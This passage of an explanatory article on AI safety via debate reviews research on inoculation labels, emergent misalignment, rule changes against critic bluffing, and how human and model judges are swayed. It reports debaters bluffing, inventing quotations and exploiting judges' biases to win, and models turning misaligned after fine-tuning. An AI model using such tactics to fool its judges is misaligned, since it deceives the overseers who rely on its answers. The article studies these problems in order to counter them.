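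Labelling at an earlier stage has the same weakness. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the researchers marked unsafe text with an invented "quarantine" token during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. Afterwards, every prompt tested with the token in it raised misalignment. Prompts that negated the label, or replaced the token with an English synonym, often did too. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt brings back more of the behaviour when it puts the model in an internal state closer to the one the label produced. Similarity between internal states predicted the effect better than similarity in wording.

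A label such as "the speaker is defending an assigned side" might keep one-sided argument out of ordinary conversations. But it also describes debate training, so the habit could return there and be rewarded. A label that mentioned tournaments instead would differ more from the debate prompt, though perhaps not by enough. A developer could check by counting misleading tactics in ordinary answers and in practice debates before training the model to win.

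These experiments don't show what labels do under reinforcement learning either. Wichers and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning and left that question to future work.

### How combative should a debater be?

David Africa, the former debating champion, finds chat models too eager to agree, but he warns that training a model to take on the character of an aggressive debater could spread bad traits beyond debates. There are several ways to train a character, and he expects a badly specified one to lead to judge hacking. He also says, anecdotally, that many people have become unpleasant after debating for a long time.

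His worry fits a result from Chang and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on harmless arguments and found that it promoted conspiracy theories more often. Tan and colleagues, in a paper Africa co-wrote, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unpopular preferences in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model then gave some misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while a model trained on popular tastes did not. Neither experiment involved an aggressive debater, but both suggest that a developer can't judge the risk just by checking whether the training examples look harmful.

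A debater can also err by conceding too readily. If Bob accepts Alice's solution without looking for a flaw, the judge doesn't learn whether it would withstand criticism. Debate training discourages this, but it also discourages Bob from conceding when Alice is right.

Bob could get a fixed reward for conceding. If a win is worth 1 and conceding is worth 0.2, he should concede whenever his chance of winning is below 20%. This would prevent some hopeless bluffs, but Bob would still bluff whenever his chance of fooling the judge was above 20%. He would also concede instead of pointing out real flaws that were hard to explain. Kenton and colleagues briefly tried a related idea, allowing draws, and found it no better than training without a critic.

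A developer could also train the critic as a separate model and discard it afterwards, so its habits never enter the weights of the model people use. Kenton and colleagues note that two models would need twice the memory, and they didn't test whether the separation makes the final model more honest.

### Changing the rules

Rules can make a misleading tactic less profitable wherever the model learned it.

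| Rule | Habit it targets | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters choose their own position | Practised defence of wrong answers | Used in training for the model that proposes an answer, but not tested separately |
| No new arguments in closing turns | Saving an attack until nobody can reply | Used in debates with human judges, but not tested separately |
| Simultaneous final statements | The same | Researchers have compared speaking orders without training, but not tested this as a cure for a trained critic |
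| Payment for an extra round | The same | Proposed; free extra replies tested |
| Penalty for unfounded criticism | Bluffing and blanket condemnation | Proposed |

Debaters who choose their own positions may have nothing to argue about. When the Qwen researchers let two debaters each propose an answer, both often gave essentially the same one, then agreed or argued about superficial details. This is partly why the researchers switched to a proposer and a critic. That setup guarantees disagreement, but it gives the critic a fixed side again.

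A ban on new arguments needs an exception for replies. One former debater suggests that each side set out its whole case at the start and add later arguments only if they respond directly to something new. The judge would have to enforce this, and a weak judge may not remember what came earlier. The rule also limits what debate can do in theory. Barnes points out that if debaters must present complete arguments at once, debate can settle only the problems in the class MA, which computer scientists believe is much smaller than PSPACE. To settle problems in the larger class, debaters must be able to go deeper into a disputed claim as the debate proceeds.

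When debaters give their final statements simultaneously, neither can answer the other's last speech. If new arguments are still allowed, both debaters can save their best attack for the end, where it will go unanswered. Simultaneous final statements therefore work best together with the ban on new arguments.

In Barnes and Christiano's proposal for extra rounds, either debater can give up some reward to continue the debate, and if both want to continue, one is chosen at random to give up the reward. Suppose a win is worth 1 and another round requires giving up 0.1. Bob ends with a false accusation that leaves Alice with a 30% chance of winning, but a reply would raise it to 80%. Giving up 0.1 to reply would increase her expected reward by 0.4 overall. If the accusation were true and a reply would raise her chance only to 35%, she would do better to stop.

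The payment favours honesty only if true replies persuade the judge more than false ones. DeepMind's experiments with free replies suggest that the benefit of a reply also depends on the judge. A reply from Alice helped the weakened judge, but in preliminary tests it made no difference with the standard judge, which was already performing adequately.

The Qwen researchers suggested a large penalty for a critic when the proposer can show that a criticism is unfounded. Let p be the chance that a false criticism wins and d the chance that it is exposed. If a win is worth 1, the penalty P makes bluffing unprofitable when

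P > p / d.

If a successful criticism earns one point, and 30% of bluffs win while 20% are exposed, the penalty for an exposed bluff must be more than 1.5 points to make bluffing unprofitable. But if the judge also mistakes 15% of sound criticisms for unfounded ones, an honest critic loses an average of 0.225 points per criticism at a penalty of 1.5. Raising a subtle flaw that has only a 20% chance of convincing the judge earns an average of 0.2 points, so the critic does better to leave it out.

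Such a penalty could do more harm than good early in training. Elasky and colleagues found that their untrained critics seldom invented objections, at rates of 0.8% to 1.7% on a benchmark called ARC and 3.0% to 10.7% on programming problems. In 14 of the 20 combinations they reviewed, at least 70% of the judge's errors came from accepting a wrong answer. Making critics object less often would probably add to those errors. In the Qwen experiment, the judge increasingly rejected correct answers as the critic trained, so a developer might introduce the penalty only once that begins.

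### Instructing and training the judge

Irving and colleagues wanted judges to punish a misleading statement once an opponent exposed it. DeepMind gave milder instructions, telling the judge to ignore persuasive language, examine Bob's criticism carefully, and decide only whether Alice's original answer was correct. The weakened judge received much the same advice and still accepted invented quotations, so instructions don't seem to make up for a judge's inability to check claims.

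People are vulnerable too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge AI-written debates about four detective stories. In most debates, one side used a tactic meant to exploit a known bias in how people or models judge: extra length, jargon, logical fallacies, or framing that anchored the judge on early information. The researchers applied these tactics equally to the side accusing the real culprit and the side accusing an innocent suspect. On average, the tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

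The debates already banned new evidence in the closing speeches, so that rule alone doesn't keep style from swaying a judge. But the figure may overstate the effect of an average attempt at manipulation, because the researchers kept only debates in which the tactic had persuaded at least one of six model judges and put none of them off. They also couldn't show that any one tactic worked on its own.

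Only 30% of people correctly identified the manipulating side. They chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. This gives some support for instructions that help judges notice manipulation, but people who weren't persuaded by a side may have found its tactics easier to spot. A judge who penalised the style would also penalise honest debaters who used it.

Directing judges towards evidence may be safer. People who cited physical evidence when explaining their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for others. Liu and colleagues propose a checklist that would make judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies before deciding, but they haven't tested it. The difference in accuracy may also arise because careful readers both cite more evidence and reach better verdicts, even without a checklist.

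Speaking order may also matter. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story always had the same side speaking first, so the difference could come from the stories. By contrast, Carro and colleagues found that a model judge favoured the second speaker. Showing each debate to some judges in one order and to other judges in the reverse order would cancel out either bias.

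Training a judge is harder. New York University's fine-tuned judge resisted two tricks that had worked on the original, but it learned from human verdicts that were sometimes wrong. Training on questions with known answers avoids that problem. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded their stronger model for correctly classifying solutions, it learned to do so reasonably well on new questions. But debate is most useful where nobody knows the answers, and a judge trained on mathematics may not resist misleading arguments about policy.

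*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that debate could produce unbiased results even with an initially biased judge, if the judge is willing to adjust when a debater points out the bias. Training could therefore reward judges for accepting sound corrections and rejecting unsound ones.

### Should the judge be a person or a model?

The October 2026 study *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested human and AI judges on scientific and technological topics unfamiliar to most people, such as mirror life. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, writing simultaneously in three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. The researchers balanced the human judges so that about half began with a correct general belief about the topic. The AI judges in the table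 received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

People didn't improve when a single consultant argued to them (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Debate had mixed effects on the models, and the smallest model in the table did much worse after reading a debate. Claude Sonnet 4 was right only 13.1% of the time when told to hold a false belief about the topic, and debate lowered this to 8.1%.

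The study shows that people can use a debate to correct themselves, but it doesn't show that they make better judges than models. Most of the models were more accurate than people even after the debate, and they had less room to improve because they began with more knowledge. The debaters also hadn't trained to win, so the human judges never faced tactics selected because they work on human judges.

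When groups of people voted, with each vote weighted by confidence, their accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate as a group added nothing. Voting brought no significant gain for models. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from a mix of five models, but it did not help panels of copies of one model. In those single-model panels, outnumbered judges switched to the majority's verdict more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

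People will probably judge only a small share of the debates because of the cost. The Qwen experiment had 512 debates in each training step, so 100 steps would require 51,200 verdicts. Liu and colleagues paid each participant $4.50 for about 15 minutes. If each verdict took that long, human judging would cost roughly $230,000 and take 12,800 hours. The computing for such a run cost about $250. A developer could instead have people judge a sample of debates throughout training and investigate whenever their verdicts began to diverge from the model judge's. This would catch tactics that fool only the model, but would miss any that also fool people.
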